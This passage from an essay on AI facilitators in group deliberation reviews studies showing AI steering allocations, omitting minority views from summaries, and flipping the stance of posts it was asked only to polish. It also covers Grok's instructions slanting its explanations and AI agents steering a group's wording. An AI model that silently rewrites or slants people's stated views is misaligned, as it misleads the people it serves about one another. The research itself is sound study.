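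Gemini also appeared to increase donations to an animal welfare charity in the first study. That finding is weaker because the first study had no unfacilitated rounds, so the comparison relies on those from the second study, which had different participants.

The finding about agreement has its own limits. In the second study, the typical unfacilitated group finished with a score of 100, so the AI had almost no room to improve on it. The members had the same information and no strong conflicts of interest, and they talked for only five minutes. In a longer discussion, they might have noticed and rejected an odd anchor, or the AI might have repeated it more often. The researchers used small, fast models from 2025 and did not tune them for the task.

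Even so, the experiment makes it plausible that an AI can change how a group allocates its money without arguing for any option. The experiment didn't test whether a human facilitator would have changed the allocation less, because it didn't include one. The researchers say they left one out because hardly anyone hires a professional for a five-minute meeting, and because differences between human facilitators would have made the comparison noisier.

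### When steering helps

A shift away from what a group would have decided alone is not always a loss. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision with a correct answer. Each member had some facts about the three candidates that everyone shared and some that nobody else had, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups usually do badly at it because they keep discussing what they all know already. An AI that had not been told which candidate was best summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when the group seemed to be settling too early.

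With the AI, 56.5 per cent of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6 per cent without it. By the definition above, this is a great deal of steering, far more than in the charity experiment, but it brought the outcome closer to what the members' own information supported. When the AI addressed the whole group, members mentioned an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI.

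Some of the improvement may have come from agreement alone, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the AI also made unanimous votes much more common. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with a similar task, in which 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some got a single written reminder to share information, and others had either a human facilitator or the AI model GPT-4o. The AI got people to share more, but neither it nor the human facilitators significantly changed the final choice.

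In hidden-profile tasks, researchers can check whether steering moved a group toward the correct answer. The choice between a park and housing has no correct answer, so the residents would need another standard for deciding how much influence is too much.

### Compared with whom?

Every estimate of how far a facilitator steers a group depends on the baseline. The charity experiment compares facilitated groups with groups that had no facilitator, the São Tomé study compares leaders with one another, and the classroom study uses a neutral moderator as its baseline. These comparisons measure different effects, but people who cite the results often treat them as measuring the same one.

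Comparing groups that have an AI facilitator with groups that have none shows how adding the AI changes what a group decides. Córdova and colleagues defend this comparison because most groups have no facilitator, so that is their practical alternative to using an AI. But arbitrary factors also influence what a group decides on its own, such as who speaks first, who talks most, and when time runs out. In one unfacilitated conversation from the charity experiment, the three members were still arguing about women and oceans when their time ended. A decision that differs from such a result may be no less the group's own.

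When an AI would replace a human chair, the natural comparison is with a human chair. This comparison is also the fairest test of the complaint that AI takes decisions away from groups, since human chairs may do so too. But if leaders differ as much as they did in São Tomé, comparing an AI with only one chair reveals as much about the chair as about the AI. Alsobay's experiment shows that researchers can test human and AI facilitators in the same study, but a good comparison needs many human chairs.

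Suppose ten competent, honest facilitators could each run the residents' evening from the same starting point, and seven would end with housing and three with a park. The park chosen with the AI's help would then be an unusual result for this group. If the ten split evenly, the park would be unremarkable, but the residents would learn that their views would not have settled the matter whoever ran the evening. The spread of results across facilitators is therefore at least as informative as the average.

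The average hides any slant that all the facilitators share. Every meeting in São Tomé had a leader, so Humphreys and colleagues accept that they could not assess the total effect of leadership. They point out that differences between leaders prove that leaders matter, but a lack of differences would not prove that they don't. Similarly, if all the facilitators in Tanzania had leaned the same way, their influence would have appeared in the results as an effect of deliberation.

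This matters more with AI, because thousands of groups may use the same model. Suppose a hundred towns each divide a budget with a different human chair, and each chair shifts the share for parks by five points, up or down at random. The shifts mostly cancel out, leaving an average of about half a point. If all hundred towns instead use one AI that cuts the share for parks by five points, the average cut is five points. Each town is steered by the same amount in both cases, but the shared AI has a much larger effect on what the country builds. The São Tomé method would miss this effect completely, because there is no variation between facilitators when there is only one. Anyone using such variance shares as an audit tool could therefore wrongly conclude that the AI had no influence.

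The residents' council could not afford a chair, so comparing its decision with what the group would have decided without a facilitator shows what buying the AI changed. To tell whether the park was their choice or the AI's, the residents also need to know what the same nine people would have decided with other competent facilitators, both human and AI. If the comparison included only AI models with similar training, every model could lead the group to the park because of that shared training, and the residents still wouldn't know whose choice it was.

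## When AI summarises, rewords or relays what members say

A facilitator can change what a group decides by changing what its members believe about one another. The residents' AI may have done so in a small way when it listed the night worker's need for parking under "convenience". The risk is greater when members read only the AI's statements, as in the Habermas Machine's groups.

Faithful representation, one of the six candidate conditions, requires that members hear accurate accounts of one another's views and that the group statement represent those views accurately. An AI can fail at this in three ways.

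| Failure | What goes wrong | How it could happen to the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A view disappears | The summary never mentions parking |
| Distortion | A view appears but says something else | A shift worker's need to park becomes "convenience" |
| False weight | A view appears to have more or less support or force than it has | "Some residents worry about rents", when six of the nine do |

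False weight is the hardest error to spot, because every sentence in the summary may be true, and the hardest to define. The simplest standard is to count how many people hold each view, but the resident who lives opposite the site has more at stake than someone three streets away. A summary can report both how many people hold a view and how much it matters to them, and it fails if readers come away with the wrong idea of either.

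A decision can still be the group's own when the AI makes a mistake. If the nine would have chosen the same park after reading an accurate note about shift work, the error was unfair to one man but did not change what they decided. An AI could also report all nine views accurately but take the decision away from the group by choosing between the park and housing itself when it wrote the draft.

### Who goes missing from a summary

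*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well language models summarise large numbers of opinions. The researchers asked 3,000 people in the United States to write about one of ten questions, including tariffs, tipping and vaccination. Five models turned batches of these opinions into 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and read a summary on the same question. They rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and balanced it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

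These raters had not contributed to the summaries they read, so a low rating could mean either that the summary had left out a view or that nobody in the batch had held it.

To compare 18 models, the researchers trained a small model on the human ratings and had it score each summary against the opinions it summarised. Its scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of about 0.48), though general-purpose models did worse as judges. On two new questions, its correlation with people's ratings of how well a summary reflected someone's view fell from 0.47 to 0.20.

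By this measure, summaries reflected minority opinions less well. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, the opinions of those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. On how AI had changed their lives, the gap was about 0.02. The researchers also used software to find opinions unlike the rest. Across all ten questions, these scored about 0.036 lower, compared with 0.001 lower for opinions picked at random, so the gap is probably not due to chance. It is small, roughly three-tenths of a point on the raters' five-point scale.

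Whether an omission is unfair depends on what the summary left out. One of the opinions that the software flagged came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of 1,000 opinions can fairly leave that out. The people who considered themselves a minority were mostly not the people the software flagged. They often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, and the researchers suggest that this made them easier to overlook. If so, the summaries favoured people who sounded sure of themselves, as town halls are often said to do.

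The paper's introduction includes order bias among the models' weaknesses. But the paper's own test of two models, using lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, found that an opinion's position in the list had no consistent effect.

How well an AI summary of a parliamentary debate represents a speaker can depend on when they spoke. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested this by having five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and the result was compared with the original speech. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle. Speaking order made much less difference in GPT-5's summaries.

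Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not help, but the effect of speaking order shrank when a model first summarised each speech separately, under headings such as position and argument, and then combined the results. The summaries still represented speakers of less widely used languages less accurately, and most models still covered left-of-centre parties more fully than the rest. The language gap persisted when the models worked from official English translations, so errors in those translations may explain some of it.

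Cunningham and colleagues attribute the party gap mainly to omission, because the summaries contained less of what the other parties said but did not clearly misreport them more. However, their method may be better at detecting omission than distortion. In their invented debate about spending money on doughnuts, a summary that swapped the supporter's and the opponent's positions scored 0.50, only slightly below the 0.56 for an accurate paraphrase. The usual method did worse, scoring the swap higher than the paraphrase.

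The two studies' findings about order may both be correct. When a model summarises 1,000 comments on tariffs, a point it skips in one comment usually survives because someone else has made it too. The parliamentary study gave a summary credit for a view only if it attributed that view to the right speaker. A group of nine residents is more like the parliament, because most of their views have only one advocate. If the summary skips the night worker, it will leave out shift work, because nobody else mentioned it.

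Neither study included summaries written by people, so we don't know whether a human secretary would have left out less. That seems doubtful, since minutes taken by people also leave out things that members said.

### Rewording that changes a position

An AI that rewords one person's contribution is more likely to change what they said than to leave them out. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve, polish or liven up short social media posts on contested topics while keeping the user's "voice and meaning". Software then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

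Every model shifted opinions on at least some topics, usually in the same direction as the other models. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. Some posts ended up on the opposite side. The table compares Gemma with GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model.

| Topic | Against, then in favour: Gemma | Against, then in favour: Luna | In favour, then against: Gemma | In favour, then against: Luna |
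|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 14.9% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 3.6% | 19.3% | 1.5% |

The newer model reversed the stance of far fewer posts, but it still did so for nearly one in five anti-feminist posts, compared with fewer than one in a hundred feminist ones.

In one example, someone mocked the United Nations for being alarmed that ice cracks in summer, and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Another model, Ministral, missed the sarcasm and returned a sincere warning tagged #ClimateAction. In another example, a sneer at the idea of a woman over 60 as president became praise for her experience.

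Changes in tone may explain part of this. Many of the posts were rude, and polishing a rude post can remove the hostility that showed which side its author was on. The scoring software learned to recognise opposition from human posts, so it may also have scored some polite objections as support. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest involving human participants to guard against such errors. But the two rewritten posts above clearly changed more than the tone of the originals.

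A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict how it will edit. Opinions and edits were only moderately correlated (0.41), and on atheism the models expressed favourable views when asked but tended to shift posts against it when editing.

A model's instructions can also slant what it writes. The social network X has a button that asks its model, Grok, to explain other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature for 78 posts about abortion and found that Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When they removed one guideline, which encouraged Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A council choosing an AI facilitator would therefore benefit from seeing its instructions.

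### How a small slant can grow

If people keep responding to one another through the same slanted AI, the slant can build up. Tsirtsis and colleagues show how by adapting a standard model of opinion change by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, their new opinion is

*λ* × (their starting opinion) + (1 − *λ*) × (the average opinion they hear from others).

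The number *λ* is a person's stubbornness. In the original model, people hear others' real opinions. Here the AI turns each opinion *x* into

*y* = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*,

where *m* is the share of the original opinion that survives and *ν* is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged.

Suppose a group's average support for housing is 0.5, stubbornness is 0.3, *m* is 0.8 and the neutral point is 0.8. If the AI rewords everyone's opinion once, average support appears to rise by

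(1 − 0.8) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06.

The members then move towards what they have heard, the AI rewords their new opinions, and so on. Once opinions settle, the total shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)) = 0.7 / 0.44 ≈ 1.59.

Average support therefore ends up about 0.095 higher, at just under 0.6.

The effect takes several rounds to build. Real support has risen by 0.042 after one round, 0.066 after two and 0.079 after three. Stubborn people also limit the effect. With *λ* at 0.5, the final shift is only 0.05, less than the one-off bias.

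The formula for the multiplier assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that each person has as much influence on others as others have on them, and that the AI rewords every message in the same way. The model also treats an opinion as a single number and assumes that nobody notices the AI's slant or allows for it. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 people, Tsirtsis and colleagues let stubbornness vary and had only 60 per cent of users rely on the AI. On abortion, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The opinions in these simulations were invented, so the result doesn't show how real Twitter users' opinions changed.

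The model describes social networks, so applying it to nine people in a room is an inference. The residents can hear each other directly and say "that's not what I meant", which the model does not allow for, and one evening has time for only a few rounds. The model better fits an online panel that meets for several weeks and whose members read one another only through the AI.

### A junior's dissent in the AI's voice

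An AI can also pass on a view without saying whose it is. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in South Korea. They worked in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and chose a team leader to promote or a contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer the safe option and juniors the bold one. Juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, though everyone was eventually paid the same.

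Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about this channel. The researchers mixed the two kinds of message so that nobody could tell that a member of the group was dissenting.

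| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (out of 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (out of 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process (out of 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors with the private channel typed more but did not send more messages, and the increase in typing was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. These juniors also felt less safe and less satisfied. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a short paper by two of the researchers on the same experiment, reports that about 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preference in every condition.

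The interviews suggest why the relay backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The seniors thought they were ignoring a machine, but the junior knew the idea was their own. Juniors were also unsure how far the AI's words were still theirs. One complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal, and another asked who would be responsible if the AI's message changed the decision.

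A relay like this can repeat every word accurately and still misrepresent how many people hold a view. One person in four held the dissenting view, but as far as the seniors could tell, nobody did. The AI could have said that the view came from a member of the group, which Lee and colleagues suggest might make people take it more seriously. But with only one junior present, this would have identified him. It would be harder to identify one resident among nine who could all use the channel.

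Only twelve juniors used the relay, and it gave them extra work because they had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its turn. The experiment therefore can't show whether hiding the author caused the damage. It also didn't include a human go-between. A chair who says "someone raised this with me before the meeting" relays a point anonymously in much the same way, and colleagues who respect the chair might listen.

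### The case for letting AI reword

Many people think more clearly than they write. A woman who can talk for ten minutes about her daughter's rent may put two flat sentences on a form, and neighbours who read only the form will underestimate her case. If an AI helps her say what she means, her neighbours will understand her view more accurately.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. In the study, 1,501 people in the United Kingdom wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote a version from each writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. Writers preferred the AI version 63 per cent of the time. Just over half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

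More than 10,000 readers, who did not know about the AI, rated its versions 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on 100-point scales. Writers near the bottom for apparent confidence gained about 18 points, while those near the top gained fewer than 3.

But the AI versions also made writers seem more extreme in their opinions, by 4.5 points, as well as less angry and better educated. Most writers said they would not want an AI to make them sound more extreme. The changes in readers' impressions were about half as large when the AI had a full paragraph to work from instead of bullet points or a rating, so someone who wants to sound like herself would do better to write a draft first.

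Röttger and colleagues treat the writer's own paragraph as the standard and call any departure from it a distortion. This standard is questionable for people who write badly, because their own paragraph may itself mislead readers. The writers' preferences don't settle the question either, since the choice-blindness experiments showed that people readily defend answers they never gave.

The AI's help also changed how much influence people had. In a follow-up, readers shifted about 1.4 points further towards the position in an AI-assisted text than towards the one in the writer's own text. This advantage was nearly 3 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, but not significant where it had changed them only a little. If only some residents use such an AI, their views may get more weight than they would have earned without it. If everyone uses it, weaker writers can catch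 up, but the group loses some information. For example, a resident may sound hesitant because she can see both sides, and it helps the others to know that.

The evidence is worse for people who are afraid to speak. The Korean juniors felt less safe when they had a protected channel. But they were risking only a small bonus in an experiment, and someone who could lose her job might accept being ignored if it let her get a warning to her managers. Lee and colleagues do not rule out a relay in such organisations. They also recommend letting senders preview, edit and approve each message and choose when it appears, which is more control than people would have over an AI delegate that argued for them unsupervised.

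### What a member's check can catch

Letting members approve the text is a sensible rule, but the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study could already change the AI version and did so only 23 per cent of the time, mostly with minor edits. The researchers then warned some of a new group of 669 writers that, among other things, AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it to their own. These writers could compare the AI text with a version they had just written, which members of a real group often won't be able to do. But nothing depended on the text, and someone with something to lose, such as a parking space, would probably read it more carefully.

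Changing the AI worked better than warning the writers. The researchers had it write several versions and picked the one that software predicted would stay closest to the writer's stance, which cut the shift towards extremity by more than half. Writers preferred the AI version 49 per cent of the time, down from 59, partly because it also made them seem less clear and confident. A company that sells writing tools has little reason to accept that drop, but a council running a consultation might accept it to represent people's views more accurately.

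A member's check can correct distortion if she compares the text with her original words before the others respond to it, and if it is easy to change. The man who works nights noticed "convenience" but let it go, because objecting would have held up eight people over one word. He might well have corrected it if the AI had asked him privately. It would be even better for a neighbour to read the summary and tell him what she thinks he wants, because she has only the words to go on, while he may read into them what he meant.

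Members can also catch omissions of their own views, provided someone asks them to look for what is missing, but they are unlikely to notice that a view they never heard is missing.

False weight is different, because no one can detect it by checking only the part about themselves. All nine residents could approve what the summary says about them while it makes one person's concern sound like everyone's. The same could happen when a facilitator keeps restating one member's unusual proposal, as in the charity experiment. The group has to check the summary as a whole, for example with a show of hands on each main point or by reading it alongside the original contributions. Nine people can do that in ten minutes. A full check would be impossible with the 8,000 participants in Bowling Green, but a few residents could each take twenty comments at random and see whether the summary covered them.

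## Ideas that come from outside the group

An AI can misreport what members said, and it can also add an idea that none of them raised, as it did when it combined the residents' wishes into a park with a few parking spaces. An idea's provenance is the record of who first put it forward, which in this case was the AI. Would the residents have less reason to call the decision theirs if they learned this?

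### Adopting an idea and choosing from a menu

Most people would probably say that a decision can still be a group's own when the idea came from outside. A resident who reads about a small park in another town and decides that a similar one would suit her street holds that opinion for her own reasons. Hardly anyone invents the policies they support. Habermas lets anyone propose a norm as a hypothesis, and Rousseau lets a foreigner draft the laws. A group that refused every outside idea would make worse decisions and be no more self-governing.

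Even if the man who works nights had thought of the parking strip, the other eight would still have got the idea from someone else. If a decision belonged only to the person who first thought of it, this one would be his alone, and no decision could belong to a group. So people must be able to make someone else's idea their own, and it is hard to see why they could do this with a neighbour's idea but never with a planner's or an AI's.

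This argument is convincing for a single idea but less so for all of a group's ideas. Suppose the AI had opened the evening with three layouts for a park, and the residents had discussed them for two hours and chosen one for reasons they could all explain. They would have fully adopted that layout, but housing would never have come up. However carefully a group deliberates, if all its ideas come from one source, it can choose only among the options that source provided.

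People always choose from a limited stock of options. Left alone, the residents would have proposed whatever they had seen in nearby towns, so a limit can't be the problem in itself. The objection is strongest when a single source supplies every option and the members have no practical way to add to the list, rewrite what is on it or reject it. Lovett and Zuehl's requirement that people have importantly different options also counts against the three layouts, because all three are parks.

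Both sides can therefore agree that what members can do with an outside idea matters more than where it came from. Human experts have supplied ideas to citizens' assemblies for decades, and one assembly received so much help that its members' authorship was in doubt.

### 150 citizens and a 460-page report

In 2018 a planned rise in France's carbon tax, a charge on fuels based on the carbon dioxide they emit, helped set off the Yellow Vests protests. President Macron responded in part by creating the Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, the government or a referendum. In return, he wanted texts ready to become law.

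Few people chosen by lot can write legislation, so the Convention's citizens had extensive help. A governance committee set the agenda and invited the speakers. Nineteen technical advisers and six legal advisers worked with the citizens, and professional facilitators ran the discussions. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) report in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* that between sessions, the facilitators compiled the citizens' proposals, the technical advisers assessed them and the legal advisers put them into legal terms. The citizens then started the next session from the reworked texts. After nine months and 6.7 million euros, they submitted 149 measures in a 460-page report.

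*Les frontières négociées des assemblées citoyennes* (Gaborit, Jeanpierre and Rozencwajg, 2022) reports that a technical adviser told observers during the fourth session that people think the Convention is 150 citizens deliberating, but in reality the advisers were there at nine o'clock the night before, filling in a document. One session later, a citizen in the transport group objected, "Who is this 'we'?", after the organisers put up a summary of the group's work that stated its intention in the first person plural.

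### How researchers traced the measures

Thirty social scientists followed the Convention in person. They took notes in plenary and group sessions, surveyed the citizens and analysed the votes, and they agreed not to interfere. They did not have a full transcript of the small-group discussions, and they did not trace all 149 measures one by one. What Giraudet and colleagues offer is the shared judgement of people who were in the room, and they sort the measures roughly as follows:

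- Measures on buildings and on the European Union's farm policy strongly reflected the experts' views.
- Lower speed limits and regulation of the food industry were some way from what most experts had suggested.
- A new crime of ecocide, meaning grave damage to the environment, and changes to the constitution went beyond what the government had asked for.

In the last working session, 63 of the citizens also answered questions about the people who had helped them. They could give more than one answer.

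| What the citizens said these people did | Facilitators | Legal and technical advisers | Invited experts | Governance committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped clarify our intentions | 52 | 42 | 48 | 33 |
| Took a direct part in forming our intentions and objectives | 21 | 20 | 13 | 5 |
| Proposed measures we hadn't thought of | 10 | 16 | 27 | 7 |

Giraudet and colleagues interpret the last row as showing that the helpers had a limited role in proposing new measures. That seems to understate the role of the invited experts, since 27 of 63 is more than four in ten. It is also hard to remember where an idea came from after nine months of discussion, and fewer than half of the participants answered. But according to the table, most of the helpers mainly clarified and refined, which fits what the researchers saw.

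Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, report that several of the recommendations had not previously been part of the established political debate. So the citizens were not just repeating the government's plans, although the ideas may already have been familiar to climate experts.

In France, the researchers relied on their notes because their own audio recordings of the small groups were largely unusable. Better records would allow a closer analysis. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) uses language models to trace how ideas in an assembly develop into recommendations or disappear.

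### Why they concluded that the citizens were in charge

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that, despite all this help, the citizens "retain full responsibility" for the result. Their main evidence is what happened when the citizens disagreed with the people steering them.

The carbon tax is the best example. In the first session, 72 of the 136 citizens who answered a survey favoured raising it to limit emissions. In the second, economists came to discuss its pros and cons, and a few citizens angrily interrupted to say they were not there to make up for the government's failures. The governance committee had planned a working group on the tax, but that working group turned to other subjects. By the final session, 57 per cent of those voting supported a five-year moratorium on discussing an increase, and 28 per cent opposed it.

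The citizens also resisted pressure from prominent members of the steering bodies to put their measures to a national referendum. They rejected a referendum on every technical measure, by majorities of 60 to 80 per cent, and asked for one only on ecocide and the constitutional changes.

These episodes show that the citizens could reject an idea that powerful outsiders wanted them to adopt, and knew they could. But the carbon tax episode is weaker evidence that they were deciding as a group. About half of those surveyed had favoured an increase, but a few loud objections took it off the agenda before the group had weighed it. The researchers observing the Convention also played a part, because one protester cited a question in their survey as proof of a hidden plan to make the Convention endorse the tax. The researchers later accepted that some of their questions could look biased and rewrote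 them.

A group can refuse one proposal without being the author of the others. The governance committee divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and labour. All five concern energy demand, so the Convention largely passed over how France should supply energy, including the role of nuclear power. The citizens did not overturn that choice, and they had little say over their sources. Gaborit and colleagues found that when the transport group named people it wanted to hear, the organisers returned a very different list. Some citizens got round this by bringing in ideas from events they had attended between sessions.

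Responsibility may be the wrong standard here, because people can be fully responsible for a text they approved without having decided what it says. The evidence supports crediting the citizens with the broad direction and several of the boldest measures, but the experts probably decided much of the detail on technical subjects such as building renovation. A parliament that relies on civil servants to draft its bills is in much the same position.

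### Agreement that left little room for dissent

The votes show little about how far the citizens supported each measure, because the organisers grouped the measures into 44 blocks of up to thirteen, and the citizens had to accept or reject each block as a whole. They learned the rules only a few hours before voting, and many complained. They rejected one block, a proposal to cut the working week to 28 hours. Another, a lower speed limit on motorways, passed with 60 per cent. Every other block got at least 85 per cent.

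Each citizen had worked on only about a fifth of these measures, in one of the five groups. For the rest, they mostly trusted one another, rating their confidence in the other groups' work at 7.8 out of 10 on average. Giraudet and colleagues observed that the facilitators systematically avoided conflict and preferred building consensus to holding votes along the way. An earlier paper by the same team, *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), describes a strong emphasis on consensus that left "little room for expressing dissent".

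Because there were few interim votes and the final votes were on large blocks of measures, it is harder to judge whether the citizens had adopted the experts' ideas. Dissent shows that members have examined a proposal and found fault with it, and a later vote in favour is stronger evidence of agreement if they could have objected and sometimes did. Here, a citizen who disliked one of the experts' measures had to speak against a group that was trying to agree, or vote down a dozen measures she supported. The votes on the two most contested proposals, on working hours and speed limits, are more informative than those on the 42 blocks that passed easily.

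Terra Nova's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, quelques enseignements pour l'avenir* (2020) accepts that so much outside expertise risks giving experts a hold over citizens, but argues that it avoids the opposite risk of leaving citizens under-informed. The trade-off is real, although Terra Nova, a think tank whose director co-chaired the convention's governance committee, was partly judging its own work.

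The wider research suggests that the trade-off depends on how organisers handle it. Newig reviewed 92 studies in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* and found substantial evidence that experts influence what assemblies recommend, though Newig does not regard that as a problem in itself. The influence is strongest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or the choice of experts is opaque or one-sided. Members are better at reaching their own judgement when they have plenty of time, experts who disagree and neutral facilitators. The nine residents had one evening and one AI, whereas the French citizens had nine months and more than a hundred people to question.

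### Twenty-four players and one shape

If experts disagree, their ideas pull a group in different directions. Copies of one AI model tend to pull in the same direction, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, measured what that does to a group. They recruited students in China to play a description game in groups of 24, in which some of the players were AI. All the players saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. Each of the 40 rounds worked like this:

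1. The software pairs the players at random.
2. Each player writes one English sentence describing the figure, without seeing the partner's.
3. Both then see the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences are. The higher the score, the more they earn.

Players knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs there were. The AI players had no special role. They were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a Chinese model released in 2025, and they made up between 0 and 75 per cent of the group.

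To find out who had shaped the final descriptions, the researchers took the words that appeared in every one of the last five rounds and looked back to when each word first came up. The score for a word is

(*A*/*a*) / (*A*/*a* + *H*/*h*),

where *A* and *H* are the numbers of times AI players and people used it in its first three rounds, and *a* and *h* are their shares of the group. A score of 0.5 means that AI used the new word exactly as much as its numbers would predict, and 1 means that only AI used it. The word-level score for a whole group is the average over these words, with common words counting for more.

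The concept-level score works the same way, but for ideas. Software clusters all the sentences by the objects, qualities and relations they mention, so that "a sitting rabbit" and "a rabbit that sits" should count as one concept. The researchers then divide the concept-level score by the word-level score. A ratio below 1 means AI influenced the group's wording more than its ideas, and a ratio above 1 means it influenced the ideas more.

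| AI players | People | Similarity of final descriptions | Concept score divided by word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | Below 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 | 1.27 |

When AI made up a third of the group, its word-level score was 0.61. Chen and colleagues describe this as AI contributing 60.7 per cent of the final words, but the score adjusts for group size, so it is not a simple share. With eight AI players and sixteen people, a word would score 0.61 if AI accounted for about 44 per cent of its early uses, which is still well above a third. The ratio of 0.60 implies a concept-level score of only about 0.36, so AI supplied more than its share of the words but less than its share of the ideas.

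When AI made up three quarters of the group, the concept-level score reached 1, meaning that every concept that lasted to the end had first spread through AI players alone. With three AI players, the group settled on describing a scene, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", but with eighteen it settled on listing parts, using words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

Yet members agreed with each other about equally strongly in the two groups, at 0.75 and 0.73, so judging the groups by convergence alone would have raised no concern about either. But people in the group with eighteen AI players agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three (p = 0.004). They were also more inclined to think that AI had led the way, though that result is less certain (p = 0.06).

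### What gave the AI its influence

The AI players' descriptions were similar before anyone had interacted, because they all came from the same model. People adapted their descriptions more from round to round than the AI players did, especially in the first half of the game, so once there were enough AI players, the group drifted towards the AI's initial descriptions. The only pressure in each exchange was the wish to match a partner.

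The researchers then changed how the AI players behaved while keeping their share at a third. When they told the AI to stick to its own descriptions, the ratio rose from 0.60 to 1.30, and the group agreed less. When they told it to imitate its partners, the ratio fell to 0.34, with no clear change in agreement. This is close to the comparison the definition of substitution calls for, since the people came from the same pool and only the AI's dispositions differed. The results suggest that a single line in an AI's instructions can affect whose ideas a group ends up with.

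After the game, the players reviewed nine of their exchanges and said whether they thought each partner was human and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. Overall, they were less willing to adopt a sentence they believed came from an AI, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Among the six people in the group with eighteen AI players, this reluctance reversed. Chen and colleagues call the reluctance protective and warn against hiding which participants are AI. The reluctance may also lead people to reject a good idea because of its source, as the seniors in the Korean experiment did when they ignored a colleague's view delivered by the AI.

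### From a naming game to a town meeting

Judging by the participant numbers, the researchers ran only one group for each AI share. Groups differ a good deal, so the drop in agreement at shares of a third and a half could partly be due to chance. The results for the highest share come from six people. All the groups described the same figure, and all the AI players came from one family of models.

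The game also had no political stakes. Calling a shape a rabbit or a set of triangles made no difference to the players' lives, and they earned money for matching each other, whatever they thought of the description. In the earlier notation, the members' views V left almost everything open, which gave the AI's dispositions about as much room to affect the outcome as they could ever have. The woman whose daughter can't afford her rent would not give up on housing just because eighteen partners in a row had described a park. The result is more relevant to choices that members care little about, such as what to call a problem or which heading to put it under. Those choices can matter later, as they did when the AI filed a night worker's need under "convenience".

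Few committees would let AI outnumber the members three to one, though an online panel with many AI delegates might. The nine residents had only one AI among them. That is close to the lowest share of AI in the game, at which the AI moved towards the people at least as much as they moved towards it. But a facilitator speaks to everyone and can write more than all the members together, as it did in the charity experiment, so its share of the conversation is probably a better guide to its influence than its share of the membership.

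### When provenance is evidence of substitution

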